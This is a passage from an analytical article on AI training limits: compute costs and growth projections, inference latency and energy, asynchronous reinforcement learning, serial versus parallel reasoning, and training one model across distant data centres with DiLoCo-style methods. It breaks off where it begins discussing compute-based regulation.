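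Nearly all of these figures come from Epoch AI, where Erdil also worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

### Money

At the September 2024 rental price of about $3.50 an hour for an H100, a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would cost about $49 billion at 40% utilisation. A run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost nearly $1 trillion even if every chip ran at its peak rate. For comparison, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on all its computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $40 billion, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

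Newer chips reduce the cost. Performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, and at that rate the $49 billion would fall to about $22 billion after two years. But renters don't always benefit, and rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026 because capacity was short.

Better chips account for only a small part of the growth in training runs. The cost of a run has grown 3.5-fold a year and performance per dollar 1.49-fold, which together give the fivefold annual growth in computation. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has grown by only about 70% a year. At these rates, a run's share of that spending doubles every year, which can't continue for long.

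### Continued growth or a slowdown?

Developers still have some room to grow faster than the chip industry. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic used only 15 to 20%. If those two companies add capacity a third faster than the world does, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% in five.

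AI companies also have growing revenue to pay for larger training runs. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Companies can also build gigawatt-scale data centres quickly, in about two years.

The main reason to expect a slowdown is money. Total capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, quadrupling their capacity every year would require total spending to more than double annually. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, also argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 without enormous commercial success, and that natural text will run out around the same time.

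Longer runs will also stop contributing to growth in training computation. The length of leading runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate it will reach nine months around 2027. The capacity of the largest site grows about 3.3-fold a year. Combined with longer runs, this gives 4.6-fold annual growth, close to the trend in training computation. Without longer runs, developers would have to build faster or combine several sites to maintain the trend.

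Developers may also choose to spend their computation on things other than a larger training run. OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI thinks it probably used more on the whole development of GPT-5, including experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model but did not seem markedly better than smaller rivals. In late 2026, its training run was still the largest with a public estimate, though companies rarely disclose these figures and may have done larger runs since.

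The table shows when the largest run, starting from Grok 4, would reach the two limits for H100s. The middle rate applies if cloud companies' spending keeps growing by 70% a year and the largest run takes a constant share of it. The slowest rate applies if spending on the largest run stays flat and only chips improve.

| Growth per year | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2 × 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | Late 2027 | Early 2032 |
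| 2.5-fold | Mid-2029 | Early 2037 |
| 1.49-fold | Late 2034 | About 2052 |

Growth in the compute used for the largest training runs will probably slow from fivefold towards 2.5-fold a year by about 2030, because the leading developers can't keep increasing their share of the world's chips. On that path, the largest run reaches 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP before 2030, and power and money limit the largest runs for years before latency does. Latency would become the main limit only if spending kept growing at its recent pace into the 2030s and batch sizes grew no faster than the number of layers.

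## Do reasoning and reinforcement learning split more easily than pre-training?

Reinforcement learning splits more easily than pre-training because most of its computation goes into writing answers, and separate answers don't depend on each other. A single answer is much harder to split because a language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Extra chips can only speed up the work within each token.

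In pre-training, the text already exists, so the model can process all the tokens of a passage at once. It reads a user's prompt in the same way. But it writes one token at a time, so an answer of 10,000 tokens takes 10,000 passes through all the layers in sequence. At 100 tokens per second, that takes 100 seconds.

### Speed and energy when a model writes

A chip has to read a model's weights from memory for every token it generates. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) calculates the effect on speed and cost. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes in 8-bit format. An H100 chip reads 3.3 terabytes per second, so reading the weights takes 21 milliseconds, which limits the chip to 47 tokens per second for each user. The arithmetic for one token takes only 0.07 milliseconds.

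If the chip serves 300 users together, it reads the weights once for all of them, and the arithmetic takes about as long as the reading. Up to that number, each extra user adds almost no time. With more users, everyone waits longer and the chip time per token stops falling.

Splitting the weights among n chips makes reading faster, but the chips then have to combine their results four times per layer. In Erdil's simplest version, the time per token is

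8 × layers × (√n − 1) microseconds + (time for one chip to read all the weights)/n.

The table applies this to an 80-layer model with 70 billion parameters in 16-bit format, serving 300 users together.

| Chips | Reading weights (milliseconds) | Combining results (milliseconds) | Tokens per second for each user | Chip time per token (minimum = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 | 0.3 | 47 | 1.0 |
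| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 154 | 1.2 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 235 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 162 | 15 |

With more than 26 chips, the model writes more slowly, whatever the developer is willing to pay.

This version assumes unlimited bandwidth, so it understates the cost of speed. Erdil's full model includes limits on bandwidth and the time it takes to start each operation. The next table compares the setting the model predicts providers will choose, given how much customers seem to value speed, with the fastest possible setting, where each set of chips serves a single user. The costs assume an H100 rents for $2 an hour, and those in the last column follow from the number of chips and the speed.

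| Model (8-bit) | Usual tokens per second | Cost per million tokens | Highest tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 107 | $0.27 | 189 | $71 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | $1.31 | 122 | $219 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | $1.10 | 215 | $36 |

Erdil measures chip time and dollars rather than joules, but chip time can be used to estimate energy roughly. For Llama 3 70B, the usual setting takes 0.48 milliseconds of chip time per token and the fastest takes 127. If each chip draws 600 watts, that is about 0.3 and 76 joules per token. Chips that mostly wait may draw less power, so the real gap is probably smaller, but the fastest setting could still use a hundred times as much energy per token as the usual one while generating text less than twice as fast.

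Both settings use speculative decoding, which makes some of the serial work parallel. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, the same way it processes a prompt. It keeps the predictions before the first one it rejects. If it accepts each prediction 80% of the time, five predictions yield about 3.4 tokens per pass. In Erdil's model, this roughly doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B in 16-bit format, from 35 to 71 tokens per second, and raises the cost by 12%.

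Serving users together saves less when texts are long. A model keeps a record of the text so far, called the KV cache, and reads all of it for every new token. Each user has a different record, so the chips can't share the reading. For Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, the record of a 100,000-token text takes up 36 gigabytes, and the weights take up about 244 gigabytes. With more than about seven such users, the chips spend more time reading records than weights. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its record to about a sixth of that size, but this requires more arithmetic.

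### Waiting for the longest attempt

Reinforcement learning proceeds in rounds. In each round, the model writes several answers to each of many problems, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Chips writing different answers do not need to communicate with each other, so a developer can use as many chips as there are answers.

The model learns nothing from many of these answers. In a common method called GRPO, it learns from the differences between answers to the same problem, so a group of answers that are all right or all wrong gives no signal. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and writes 16 answers, there is an 85% chance that all of them are wrong. Harder problems therefore increase the share of computation spent on writing answers, which is the part that splits easily.

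But the answers differ greatly in length. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Meituan, reports that the longest 1% of answers can be more than ten times as long as the median. If the median answer takes one minute, a round of 4,096 answers would have about 41 that take more than ten minutes. Adding chips barely shortens the wait, because each remaining answer must be written serially. In a synchronous system, where training starts only when every answer is complete, most chips are idle for most of the writing stage. According to *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most large-scale systems still work this way.

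Hu, Liu and their co-authors argue that discarding the slowest answers would lose the most useful reasoning and bias the model towards short answers. Their system, DORA, keeps several versions of the model running at once. The version that starts an answer also finishes it, while training continues with the answers that are ready. Compared with synchronous training, DORA made writing answers up to 8.2 times as fast and the whole process up to 2.12 times as fast. Amdahl's law predicts this difference if writing originally took about 60% of each round, which is within the 50 to 80% range that Hu and colleagues give. Meituan used DORA on thousands of chips to train a model with about 500 billion parameters.

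### Learning from a slightly old model

In asynchronous reinforcement learning, such as DORA, some chips keep generating text with an older version of the model while others train the next one. This removes much of the waiting and makes slow links tolerable. The generating chips need new weights after each round but send back little more than text. In pre-training, by contrast, the copies of a model must exchange gradients as large as the model itself at every update.

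Prime Intellect, an American company, tested this over the internet in 2025. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a model with 32 billion parameters. Training ran in a trusted cluster, while the model generated answers on chips supplied by contributors around the world. Each round used 4,096 answers, 16 to each of 256 problems. Sending out the 62 gigabytes of weights took 14 minutes on average, so the contributors' chips were using weights about two rounds old. Generating the answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as training.

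In the run with shorter answers, a full set of checked answers arrived about 22 minutes after the new weights, and training on it also took about 22 minutes, so the training chips rarely waited. Jaghouar and colleagues report almost perfect overlap in the run with longer answers too, but this is harder to reconcile with their figures, because a full set took 29 minutes to arrive and only 21 to train on.

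When strangers' chips generate answers, a trusted computer has to check that they ran the right model. It can do this up to 100 times faster than the answers were generated, because it reads each finished answer in parallel. Preparing the evidence for these checks slowed generation by only about 1%.

The resulting model was only slightly better than the one it started from. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 76.6 to 78.8, and on a coding benchmark from 66.1 to 67.8, while its score for following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Jaghouar and colleagues note that the original model had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning, which left less room for improvement. The run is good evidence that this kind of training can be done over slow links, though it gives little evidence that the gains can be large.

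Later systems reduce the delay. *AuroraRL* (2026) sends only the weights that have changed, which it reports as about 1% per round. If the same share changed in INTELLECT-2, and recording each changed weight's position took twice as much space as the weight itself, each broadcast would take about 25 seconds instead of 14 minutes. *TensorHub* (2026) tested training in one data centre and generating text in another. When every group of text-generating chips fetched the weights separately, each chip waited 7.8 seconds. When one group fetched the weights and passed them on locally, only that group's two chips had to wait for the slow link between the data centres, and they waited 2.5 seconds.

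Prime Intellect's next model, INTELLECT-3, has 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for each token, and used up to 512 H200 chips. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) describe its training system in *INTELLECT-3*. The system updates the weights even in the middle of an answer, so one answer may contain parts written by several versions of the model. It discards answers that span too many versions. Whenever a group of answers is complete, the system starts another, which keeps the chips that write answers busy.

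With standard software for spreading text generation over many servers, adding servers soon stopped increasing throughput. Prime Intellect instead ran each server independently, and throughput grew in proportion to the number of servers. The finished model scored 90.8% on AIME 2024, but part of its improvement came from training on example answers before reinforcement learning began.

However, old answers can harm learning. Jaghouar and colleagues found that delays of up to four rounds made no difference to the progress of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. But *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that allowing longer delays slowed early learning, and *Stale but Stable* (2026) found that training became less stable as the answers got older. Part of the delay builds up while finished answers wait to be used for training, and better scheduling can reduce this wait. The rest builds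 up while the model is writing, so long answers are older by the time they are complete.

### Many attempts or one long chain?

A developer can also use extra computation on a single hard question by having the model write many answers in parallel or reason for longer in one answer. Which works better depends on whether later steps need the results of earlier ones.

Suppose a problem takes 20 dependent steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. Only 1.2% of complete attempts are right, so the model needs about 60 parallel attempts, or 1,200 steps, for an even chance of at least one correct answer. If it can detect a wrong step, it can retry that step before moving on, and a single chain takes 25 steps on average. The parallel attempts finish slightly sooner but take 48 times as much computation. If the model can't detect its mistakes, a longer chain helps much less. Parallel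 attempts can still help, but only if there is some way to pick out the right answer.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) argues that more parallel computation is not enough to solve many important problems. The paper calls a problem parallel if a circuit of reasonable size can solve it in a number of layers that grows very slowly, as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. It calls all other problems inherently serial. One example is predicting the paths of many colliding objects, where each collision determines the next.

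A standard language model has a fixed number of layers, so one pass through it can't in general solve problems that need many serial steps. Making it wide enough to compensate could take exponentially many parameters. The model can get round this limit by writing out its reasoning, because each token goes through all the layers and becomes an input to the next pass. On this view, long chains of reasoning provide serial steps that no number of short answers can replace.

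The proof relies on the widely believed but unproven assumption that some problems with reasonably fast solutions can't be parallelised. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the proof covers only the hardest cases. Most cases that people care about may have parallel solutions, and an approximate answer may be good enough. The hypothesis is therefore a strong reason to expect some reasoning to stay serial, but it doesn't show how much.

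Experiments usually compare one long chain of reasoning with several parallel answers at equal computation. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), for example, gives one lengthened chain the same number of FLOP as writing and scoring two, four or eight answers. But the same number of FLOP can take different amounts of time and energy. At 100 tokens per second, eight parallel answers of 4,000 tokens each take 40 seconds, while one chain of 32,000 tokens takes 320 seconds.

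The long chain also reads eight times as much from its KV cache. With Mistral Large 2's record size and 3.44 picojoules per bit, these reads take about 5,100 joules, compared with 630 for the short answers. The arithmetic takes roughly 3,800 joules in either case, so the long chain uses about twice as much energy overall if enough users share the reading of the weights.

### Dividing one task among agents

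Developers also divide tasks among AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps on their own. Agents can exchange messages, so they can divide a task more flexibly than separate attempts can, but writing and reading those messages takes tokens.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 arrangements of agents at equal computation. On web navigation, where agents can explore different pages at once, a group without a central coordinator did 9.2% better than a single agent. On planning tasks, where each decision limits the next, every kind of group did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent. Because the token budget was fixed, messages between agents left fewer tokens for reasoning. These results support the serial scaling hypothesis more directly than the theory does, although dividing a plan among agents differs from writing several complete plans.

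*Silo-Bench* (2026) measures how much the need to coordinate lowers success rates by giving each agent in a group only part of the information and comparing the group with a single agent that has all of it. Groups of two had success rates 15 to 49% lower than the single agent's. Groups of 50 had rates 80 to 100% lower on the two harder of the three difficulty levels. The single agent's success rate differed by only about 15 percentage points between the easiest and hardest levels, so most of the loss came from coordination. But these tasks are small enough for one agent to handle, so a group has little to gain.

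Much larger groups can work when the agents rarely need to communicate. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) reports that over 2,000 agents rewrote one of Prime Intellect's programs in another programming language in two weeks. The agents used more than 200 billion tokens and exchanged 16,758 messages, or about one for every 12 million tokens. They could also copy the existing program and check their work against it. The company gives no comparison with a smaller group, so it is unknown how much time the extra agents saved.

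### The limit set by long tasks

Most of the computation in reinforcement learning can escape the bandwidth limits on pre-training, because writing answers needs neither fast links between sites nor a single large site. The training step has the same limits as before. But a round can't be much shorter than the longest attempt, unless the developer accepts answers from older versions of the model. If answers may be up to K rounds old, each round must last at least

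(time for the longest attempt)/K.

The table shows how many rounds fit into three months. It leaves out the time for training, and the last column assumes that answers can be four rounds old.

| Longest attempt | Rounds without overlap | Rounds with a delay of four |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens at 100 per second | 24,700 | 98,800 |
| One hour | 2,200 | 8,800 |
| Eight hours | 270 | 1,100 |

At the latency ceiling that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated, a pre-training run could make 2.2 billion updates in the same time. A reinforcement learning run can make several updates per round (INTELLECT-2 made eight), but it still has far fewer chances to generate answers with an improved model. To use a lot of computation, it therefore has to do much more work in each round.

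If a model with 37 billion active parameters writes answers averaging 10,000 tokens, writing one answer and training on it takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Matching Grok 4's computation in three months, with 24,700 rounds, would require about 7 million answers per round, compared with INTELLECT-2's 4,096. Chips could write those answers in parallel, but it is unclear whether a model would learn much more from millions of answers per round than from thousands.

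Longer tasks make this problem worse. If an agent needs eight hours to finish a task and training waits for the final result, a three-month run has time for only about 270 rounds, however many chips it uses. A developer could get more rounds by scoring parts of the task separately, but only if the quality of the early steps can be judged before the task is finished.

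## Can one model be trained across distant sites?

Developers can train one model across distant sites if each site works alone for many training steps before the sites merge their results. Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model this way in 2026, using chips in four regions of the United States. Published tests have all been much smaller than the largest training runs, which use thousands of times as much computation as this one.

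The main reason to spread a training run across sites is electric power, because by 2030 the largest runs may need more power than one site can supply. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* also lists shortages of cooling and floor space.

A company may train a model across buildings in the same part of a country, joined by its own optical fibre, or across data centres in different regions, using existing long-distance links. Volunteers may also contribute chips over the internet. These arrangements differ mainly in bandwidth, which can be more than ten thousand times as high on dedicated fibre as on an ordinary link between regions.

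### What a slow link costs

With ordinary data parallelism, the sites would have to combine their gradients at every update. The 16-bit gradients of a 12-billion-parameter model take up 24 gigabytes, or 192 gigabits. Sending them at 4 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) takes 48 seconds.

Suppose that the computation for each step, meaning one update, takes 2 seconds. If two sites exchange gradients at every step, their chips compute for 2 seconds out of every 50, or 4% of the time. If they exchange only after every 500 steps, they compute for 1,000 seconds and then wait for 48, so they compute for about 95% of the time. In general, for H steps of s seconds each and an exchange that takes c seconds, the share of time spent computing is

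Hs/(Hs + c).

With eight sites instead of two, an all-reduce sends 1.75 times as much data from each site, and the exchange takes 84 seconds.

Distance matters much less here. Even 15,000 kilometres of fibre would delay a signal by only about 75 milliseconds, which is short compared with a two-second training step. Tensor parallelism still has to stay within a site because it exchanges data in every layer.

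### Nearby sites on dedicated fibre

Some dedicated links are fast enough for sites to exchange gradients at every step. Internet2, which runs a network for American universities, has connected two data centres 300 kilometres apart at 57.6 terabits per second (Tbit/s), and plans to reach more than 138 Tbit/s. DriveNets (2026), a networking company, says its equipment joins two clusters of H200 chips 52 miles (84 kilometres) apart at 111.2 Tbit/s, with a delay of 0.9 milliseconds.

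These links still have much less bandwidth than the network inside a building. An H100's link to other servers carries 0.4 Tbit/s, so Internet2's 57.6 Tbit/s equals the combined bandwidth of 144 chips' links. The chips at each site therefore add up their own gradients first, and only the total is sent between sites. The table shows how long sending it takes if the link runs at full speed.

| Link | Gradients of a 12-billion-parameter model | Gradients of a 340-billion-parameter model |
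|---|---|---|
| 4 Gbit/s | 48 seconds | 23 minutes |
| 25 Gbit/s | 7.7 seconds | 3.6 minutes |
| 57.6 Tbit/s | 3 milliseconds | 0.09 seconds |
| 111.2 Tbit/s | 2 milliseconds | 0.05 seconds |

NVIDIA trained its Nemotron-4 model first on 3,072 chips in one data centre, then on about 1,500 chips in each of two data centres roughly 1,000 kilometres apart. The divided cluster kept over 96% of the single-site throughput, partly because traffic between the sites ran at the same time as traffic within them.

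The arithmetic makes that result plausible. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s, the cluster needs about 6.6 seconds to process a batch of 4 million tokens. Sending the gradients in that time requires a link of about 0.8 Tbit/s, which is well within the capacity of dedicated fibre. But the 96% figure comes from NVIDIA itself, and 3,072 chips is a small cluster by 2026 standards.

Companies already train models across nearby buildings on a much larger scale. Meta runs training jobs across buildings that house hundreds of thousands of chips. Google has three sites about 15 miles apart around Omaha and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln, Nebraska. SemiAnalysis expected the four sites to form a single gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026.

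Two sites linked by dedicated fibre still don't behave exactly like one. Training sends a few very large transfers in bursts, and if they overload the link, packets get lost and chips at both sites wait. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers at Ohio State University therefore consider network software as important as bandwidth.

### Exchanging results less often

Without dedicated fibre, the sites have to exchange less. Google DeepMind introduced a method for this in 2023 called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. It works in rounds:

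1. Every site starts with the same parameters.
2. Each site trains its own copy for H steps on its own share of the data, with an ordinary optimiser such as AdamW.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The sites then average these differences.
4. An outer optimiser treats the average difference as a gradient and updates the starting parameters. Every site begins the next round from the result.

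Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and ends the round at 0.90 at one site and 0.96 at the other. It fell by an average of 0.07, so plain averaging would restart both sites from 0.93. DiLoCo's outer optimiser has momentum, meaning that it carries over part of its earlier movement, so it may go below 0.93 if previous rounds also lowered this parameter. In the original experiments, momentum gave a much better model than plain averaging.

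According to ZDNet Korea, Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that DiLoCo with eight groups of chips performed about as well as fully synchronised training while using 500 times less communication.

DiLoCo reduces total traffic, but the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Each site processes only part of the total batch, so its local updates are noisier than those of a single large cluster. The sites still have to send the whole model at once when they exchange, so peak traffic is no lower and the chips sit idle during the transfer.

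### Smaller pieces and fewer bits

Streaming DiLoCo, a version from 2025, divides the parameters into fragments and exchanges each one at a different time. The sites also keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge it a few steps later. If the delay is short, model quality hardly changes.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) splits the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one at each step. For the 12-billion-parameter model, an average fragment is 8 gigabits, which takes two seconds to send at 4 Gbit/s. An exchange among eight sites would take 3.5 seconds. The method allows two steps, or four seconds, for each exchange, so the chips would never have to wait. This requires a 24-fold reduction in traffic, whereas the version that stops and waits needed a 500-fold reduction to reach 95%.

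Sites can also use fewer bits for each number they send. Douillard and colleagues tested this on a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 26 billion tokens, with simulated hardware failures throughout.

| Bits per number | Increase in validation error | Average text score | Average vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | – | 55.4 | 36.6 |
| 4 | 0.09% | 55.3 | 34.4 |
| 2 | 32% | 42.6 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 83% | 37.3 | 0.0 |

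Using four bits seems safe but using two seems disastrous, at least with this simple form of compression. The lower vision score at four bits comes mostly from one benchmark, MMMU, where scores also fluctuated in the other experiments.

Together these techniques greatly reduce the bandwidth sites need. The next table gives results from Douillard and colleagues' simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model trained across eight data centres, with chips computing 95% of the time.

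| Method | One-second steps (Gbit/s) | Five-second steps (Gbit/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 198 | 40 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 bits | 3.3 | 0.68 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 bits | 0.84 | 0.17 |

*Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the work (Douillard, 2026), compares bandwidths of 198 Gbit/s and 0.84 Gbit/s, a 236-fold reduction. Compression accounts for about a factor of four of that reduction. With 16-bit numbers in both cases, the reduction is 60-fold.

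### Sites that don't wait for one another

Even with overlapping exchanges, Streaming DiLoCo makes the sites wait for one another, so a slow or broken site delays the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo removes this need to wait. It divides the chips into groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model, and a separate program, the syncer, merges their work. The syncer runs on ordinary processors, which fail less often than AI chips.

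Each learner trains continuously and reports to the syncer how many steps and tokens it has completed. When a fragment is due, the syncer needs a report from only one learner, but it waits briefly for more if there is time. It then collects the fragment from the learners that have reported, merges the copies, applies the outer update and sends out the result. Each learner replaces its copy of the fragment when the new one arrives.

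Learners that have done more work count for more. The syncer's weight for each is

tokens processed × tokens per step.

If a learner loses half its chips and processes half as many tokens in the same number of steps, its weight falls to a quarter.

The short wait is essential to quality. Douillard and colleagues tested eight learners on two generations of Google's chips, where the slowest learners ran 18% behind the fastest, and added random differences in speed.

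| Syncer's rule | Useful time | Average text score | Average vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Continue after the first report | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Continue after the first report and a short wait | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the wait, the syncer usually merged only one learner's work at a time. Fully independent sites would have kept their chips just as busy but produced a much worse model.

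Having many learners can also lower the model's quality. The differences that learners send are almost at right angles to one another, so they partly cancel when averaged. The average is about 35% as long as a typical difference with eight learners, and 25% with 16. Douillard and colleagues therefore average the lengths and directions separately for most of the model. With 16 learners, this raised the average vision score from 28.2 to 33.6, still below the 36.8 reached with two learners. They suggest that larger models and longer training would reduce the drop in quality.

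*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* requires the sites to agree only approximately on the parameters. The sites do part of the mixing while they compute, then pause computing for a second step that brings their parameters closer together. More mixing in the second step makes training more stable but leaves the chips idle for longer. In tests on models with up to a billion parameters, training progressed about as well as with DiLoCo.

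### Tests with failing chips

Douillard and colleagues also simulated how much work a huge cluster would lose to failures. They assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. The table gives the share of the cluster's time spent on useful steps. "Elastic" training can continue on the remaining chips after a failure, following a short reconfiguration.

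| Method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster, not elastic | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| One cluster, elastic | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Eight learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

Eight learners with 1.2 million chips in total do as well as a single elastic cluster of 150,000 chips, because each failure interrupts only one learner. Google DeepMind's announcement compares 88% with 27%, but the 58% for an elastic cluster is the fairer baseline, since Google already has elastic training.

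The simulation's assumed failure rate is also high. Meta's Llama 3 run averaged one interruption per chip every 5.8 years. At that rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 207,000 do in the simulation, where an elastic cluster does useful work 80 to 88% of the time. Eight learners would still do better, but by a much smaller margin.

To see how failures affect learning, the team trained real models on thousands of chips and shrank the batches as if chips were failing in a much larger cluster. They trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens using eight learners, with simulated failures at the rate for 1.2 million chips. It averaged 69.8 on text and 58.6 on vision, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training without failures.

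A learner that has been offline for a long time needs a fresh copy of the parameters and optimiser state from another learner. Douillard and colleagues calculate that this causes no delay if the network can carry an extra 3N/H parameters per step, where N is the number of parameters in the model and H is the number of steps between merges. For 12 billion parameters in 16-bit format, 24 steps between merges and two-second steps, the extra traffic is 12 Gbit/s. A 4 Gbit/s link would be enough for normal training, but restoring a lost site over it would delay the others.

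The same procedure lets a run borrow idle chips. In one experiment, four learners were always available and another 12 joined for half of the computation. Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 62% of the time the four learners would have taken alone, which is what perfect division of the work would give. Ordinary data parallelism took 80%, and with only one extra learner it was slower than with none.

### The run across four regions

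The failures were simulated, but Google DeepMind also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on chips that were physically far apart. Three of the eight learners were in the West, two in the South, two on the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. The links between regions carried 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Training ran about as fast as it did with all eight learners in one data centre, because each exchange between learners took no longer than a computing step.

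According to the announcement, the system was more than 20 times faster than "conventional synchronization methods", meaning ordinary data parallelism over the same slow links. Douillard and colleagues call this comparison "somewhat contrived", since a developer planning a large run would arrange more bandwidth in advance. In the example with two-second steps and 4 Gbit/s of bandwidth, exchanging gradients at every step makes training 25 times slower, so a speedup of about 20 times is unsurprising. It is not evidence that dispersed training outperforms an ordinary cluster at one site.

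The run does show that low-communication training loses almost no speed over links that data centres already have. The evidence on quality comes from the other experiments. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with eight learners averaged 68.0 on text, compared with 67.8 for ordinary training, and scored slightly lower on vision. At 2 billion parameters, low-communication training scored slightly worse than ordinary training on text after 26 billion tokens, but slightly better after 260 billion and 1.3 trillion.

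After further training on instructions, the 5-billion-parameter models were harder to rank. The one trained with Decoupled DiLoCo scored 18.6 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, and the ordinary one scored 21.4. On grade-school mathematics, the Decoupled DiLoCo model led by 35.4 to 23.8. Such large differences in opposite directions suggest that the tests are too noisy to reveal a small loss of quality. Acker and colleagues found in 2025 that their version of DiLoCo did worse than data parallelism from pre-training onwards, so the result also depends on how well developers implement the method.

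### Volunteers on the internet

Volunteers have slower and less reliable connections, and they may not trust one another. Contributors have already used their chips to generate answers for INTELLECT-2's reinforcement learning, but pre-training is harder to share because contributors have to send back changes to the model, and checking those changes generally means repeating some of the training.

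*Covenant-72B* (Lidin et al., 2026) describes a run in which participants pre-trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet without having to trust one another.

"Volunteer" is a slightly misleading word at this size, because every participant in DiLoCo needs a complete copy of the model. Training in 32-bit normally takes 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 72 billion parameters needs about 1.15 terabytes, the memory of 15 H100s. Other methods reduce the memory each participant needs by dividing the layers among them, and redirect work when a machine fails. But participants then have to send results over the slow links for every batch.

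The next table compares these dispersed runs with Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It assumes 20 tokens per parameter for each, so the figures are rough.

| Run | Parameters | FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter | Grok 4 is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, four regions | 12 billion | 1.7 × 10²² | 29,000 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 6.2 × 10²³ | 800 |

The largest direct comparison of quality in the Decoupled DiLoCo paper used a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. Training it took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, and training Grok 4 took about 17,000 times as much.

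### How large could a dispersed run become?

The main argument for expecting much larger dispersed runs is that several sites together can supply more power than one. By Epoch AI's upper estimates for 2030, they could power a run about seven times as large as a single site could.

Bandwidth need not prevent training across distant sites if they have dedicated fibre. A dense model trained with 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would have about 13 trillion parameters, and its 16-bit gradients would total 207 terabits. With batches of 60 million tokens, a three-month run would make an update every 1.8 seconds. Two sites could exchange gradients at every update over a link of about 112 Tbit/s, almost exactly the capacity DriveNets says it has installed. Using Decoupled DiLoCo's 24 fragments would reduce the requirement to about 5 Tbit/s, or 1.2 Tbit/s with 4-bit numbers.

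Smaller batches would require more bandwidth. With batches of 4 million tokens, updates would come 15 times as often, and exchanging gradients at every update would take about 1,700 Tbit/s.

Mixtures of experts are also harder to train across distant sites, because the sites have to exchange all the parameters even though each token uses only a few of them. DeepSeek's V3 has 18 times as many parameters as it uses for any one token, so sites training it would have to send about 18 times as much data as sites training a dense model that does the same arithmetic per token. Douillard and colleagues found little loss of quality in mixtures of experts, but the largest they tested had only 3.8 billion active parameters.

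Over the internet, at 4 Gbit/s, a single exchange of those 207 terabits would take over 14 hours, so three months would allow only about 150 exchanges. Compression to four bits would allow about 600. Nobody knows whether copies of a model that train separately for hours at that scale can still merge into a good one, but the small experiments give little reason to expect it.

Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, says that decentralised runs are unlikely ever to use more computation than centralised ones, but that they are improving quickly and may narrow the gap. That seems right for volunteers, who would need far more chips as well as faster links. A company with several large data centres is in a much better position because it already has the chips and can buy the fibre. It could start with nearby sites that exchange gradients at every step, and switch to low-communication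 training only when the next available power is too far away for that.

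## What do these costs mean for rules based on training compute?

The European Union and two American states regulate AI models according to how much computation went into training them. Dividing a training run among many sites doesn't reduce that amount, so a limit on total computation still applies. Rules that depend on finding large data centres are more vulnerable, because they work only while developers have good reasons to keep their chips together.

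### Why regulators count computation

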